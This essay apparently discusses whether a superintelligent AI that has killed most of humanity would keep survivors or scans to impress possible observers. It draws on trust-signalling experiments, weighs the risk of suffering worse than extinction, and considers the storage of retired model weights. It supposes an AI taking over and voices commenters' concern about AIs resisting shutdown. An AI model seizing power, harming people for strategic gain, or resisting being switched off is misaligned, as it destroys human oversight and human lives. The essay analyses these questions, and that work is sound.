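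An AI that keeps humans for show resembles the donor, so human judges might well find it sneaky. That doesn't mean they would prefer an AI that killed everyone, because the experiments compare selfish charity with harmless self-interest, such as advertising. Anyone judging the AI will also have in mind that it could have killed everyone, which should help it, as the reminder helped the store owner. The AI in the worked case could gain little from this, because it did kill almost everyone.

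The AI's record would also make keeping the settlement seem less good. In *Moral contamination*, participants rated the same good deed as less good the more immoral the person who did it. This was true even of small kindnesses, such as giving a homeless man a penny or holding a door open for an elderly woman. Participants still gave some credit for the penny, so people might give the AI a little credit for the settlement too.

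### Whether the AI should have done the sums

Human judges may also dislike the AI for having worked out whether kindness would benefit it. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, participants could check exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants thought about the cost. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted people who cooperated this way more, and those people were in fact more trustworthy.

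Later evidence is mixed. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first design with 1,306 pairs of players. Helping the victim of a cheat cost the first player between nothing and ten pence, and the player could check the exact cost before deciding. The second player then decided how much of another ten pence to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first player chose what share to return.

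Of the first players, 78 per cent looked up the cost when the second player could not see how the decision was made, and 69 per cent did when the second player could. Helpers who had not looked returned 49 per cent of the money, and those who had looked returned 44 per cent, so not looking was a sign of trustworthiness. The second players hardly used this sign, entrusting 63 per cent of their money to helpers who hadn't looked and 61 per cent to those who had, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer among players who had understood the game best, at 68 against 63 per cent.

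FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the original study, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, and that attempt failed. It was part of a project by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, which retested 26 online experiments and reproduced 14. The project tested only one result from each paper, so the failure does not refute everything that Jordan and colleagues found. Together, the studies suggest that people do act less calculatingly when others are watching, but that others trust them only slightly more for it, at best.

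*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) reports a related experiment that is more troubling for the AI. Participants divided money generously or meanly, then played a game in which others decided whether to trust them. Only some knew in advance that their first choice might matter later. Generosity won more trust when it came from people who had not known, provided the others could be sure it was real. Many writers have published arguments that observers may judge an AI by how it treats humans. An AI that has read them is in the position of the participants who knew, so it can no longer show the more convincing kind of generosity. Appeals like Turchin's may persuade some AIs to spare people, but they also make sparing people weaker evidence that an AI can be trusted.

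### How much this reveals about alien judges

The participants in these studies were adults, mostly recruited online, who judged other humans in familiar situations. Aliens may not share the feelings that make a self-interested gift seem sneaky, and an alien AI may have no such feelings. Even the human verdicts were unstable, since two sentences about what the store owner could have done were enough to reverse them.

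Some reasons to care about motives do not depend on human psychology. *Cooperate Without Looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models a game in which one player may check how much it would sacrifice by cooperating before it decides, and the other chooses whether to continue the relationship. The sacrifice is usually small but occasionally very large. A partner who always checks will let you down when it is large, so you have reason to prefer one who does not check. Any species that depends on partners could arrive at this preference. But it would care about the AI's motives only to predict the AI's behaviour, and might have no opinion on whether the AI had treated the humans well.

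Another model gives even less reason to expect that the humans would be treated well. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people who contribute to a joint project win the trust of others who are choosing partners, by showing that they are willing to make a sacrifice. The conditions for this to work don't depend on the benefit the contribution produces, so they hold even if it is useless, as some displays of loyalty are. Observers who judged an AI this way would be as impressed if it gave up a galaxy to build an empty monument as if it gave up the galaxy for its creators, so they would have no reason to insist that the creators be happy.

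### Lives worse than extinction

One reader of the 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence feared that such appeals reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of suffering on a vast scale. The letter gave the AI reasons to keep humans, but the reader doubted that those reasons would lead the AI to give humans lives worth living. An AI that keeps people to impress an observer will look after them only as well as the observer requires. If the observer checks only how many people are alive, the AI may keep many people in wretched conditions. If a buyer wants scans, the AI has no reason to ask what the buyer will do with them.

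Threats are a further danger. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would want to do something as bad as death to humans once they were so powerless, but allows that an AI might do so as a threat, in which case the outcome would probably be worse than death. The argument for keeping humans as a display depends on somebody caring what happens to them, and anyone who cares can also be blackmailed with threats to harm them.

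The usual reply is that an AI that keeps people alive gives up almost nothing more by making them comfortable, so even a slight chance that some observer will check on their welfare should be enough reason to do it. Rewards can also depend on how well the people are treated, as Matolcsi's do. Nobody gains by blackmailing an observer who is known never to give in, though the observer would have to be very firm.

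These replies answer the worry about neglect well, since an AI has little to gain by neglecting people. They are weaker when buyers want something cruel or when observers cannot see inside the settlement. A right to die would help, because settlers could refuse to go on rather than endure the worst treatment, but an AI that needed them for its display would be reluctant to grant that right. The right would also do little for people in the archive, because a buyer could start them again from the same scan.

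How much danger is acceptable depends on how bad the bad lives are. Suppose a miserable life is *k* times as bad as a good life is good, and compare both with extinction. Keeping people alive then does more good than harm if the share of miserable lives is below

1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

If *k* is 1, up to half of the lives could be miserable. If *k* is 9, the limit is 10 per cent, and if *k* is 99, it is 1 per cent. Turchin estimates that publishing his message raises humanity's chance of survival by about one per cent. With *k* at 9, the message would do harm on balance only if more than a tenth of the extra lives were miserable. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering would reject this calculation and might well prefer that the message did not exist.

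Turchin discusses the possibility that his message could do harm. He admits that sending it is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of many people takes a risk on behalf of all of them, but he knows of nobody better placed to send it. The reader who raised the objection was also unsure whether the open letter would change the risk of extinction or of suffering in either direction.

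### Retired AI models

Humans already face a small version of the AI's choice, with the roles reversed. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to storing the weights of its retired models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model again. A stored model is in much the same position as a paused scan, and future AIs may judge how humans treated earlier ones.

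People who discuss AI safety disagree about whether this is good treatment. One commenter wanted humanity to go further and promise that, if the future goes well, it will honour the preferences of AIs, even misaligned ones, as long as they were not destructive. Another approved of storing weights and considering the models' welfare later, when civilisation is more mature. But this commenter thought that asking a model for its demands and granting some of them, as Anthropic has done, was a very bad idea, and suspected that people there were applying human intuitions to something that is not human. A third, writing under the open letter, wanted a commitment never to turn any AI off completely, only to slow it down or archive it, so that no AI would have to resist being switched off. This commenter regretted that humanity had already broken such a rule with Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's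 Bing chatbot.

Storage is probably better for a model than for a person. The copy is exact and can be made without cutting up a brain, and a model is already idle when it is not answering anyone. A scanned human loses a continuous life, with a body and a family. It is also uncertain whether a model has any interests that storage could protect. If it does, and one of them is being useful to somebody, keeping its weights on a disk that nobody reads would not satisfy that interest.

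Humans also have mixed motives for storing models. A company that stores weights may hope that its models will be easier to control, and that the public and later AIs will think better of it. By the standards in Newman and Cain's experiments, those motives would taint the gesture, but deletion would still be no better for the models. An AI that had stored a billion people could cite the practice in its own defence. Humans who consider storage good enough for models would then have to answer that the models, unlike the people, did not have to die to be stored.
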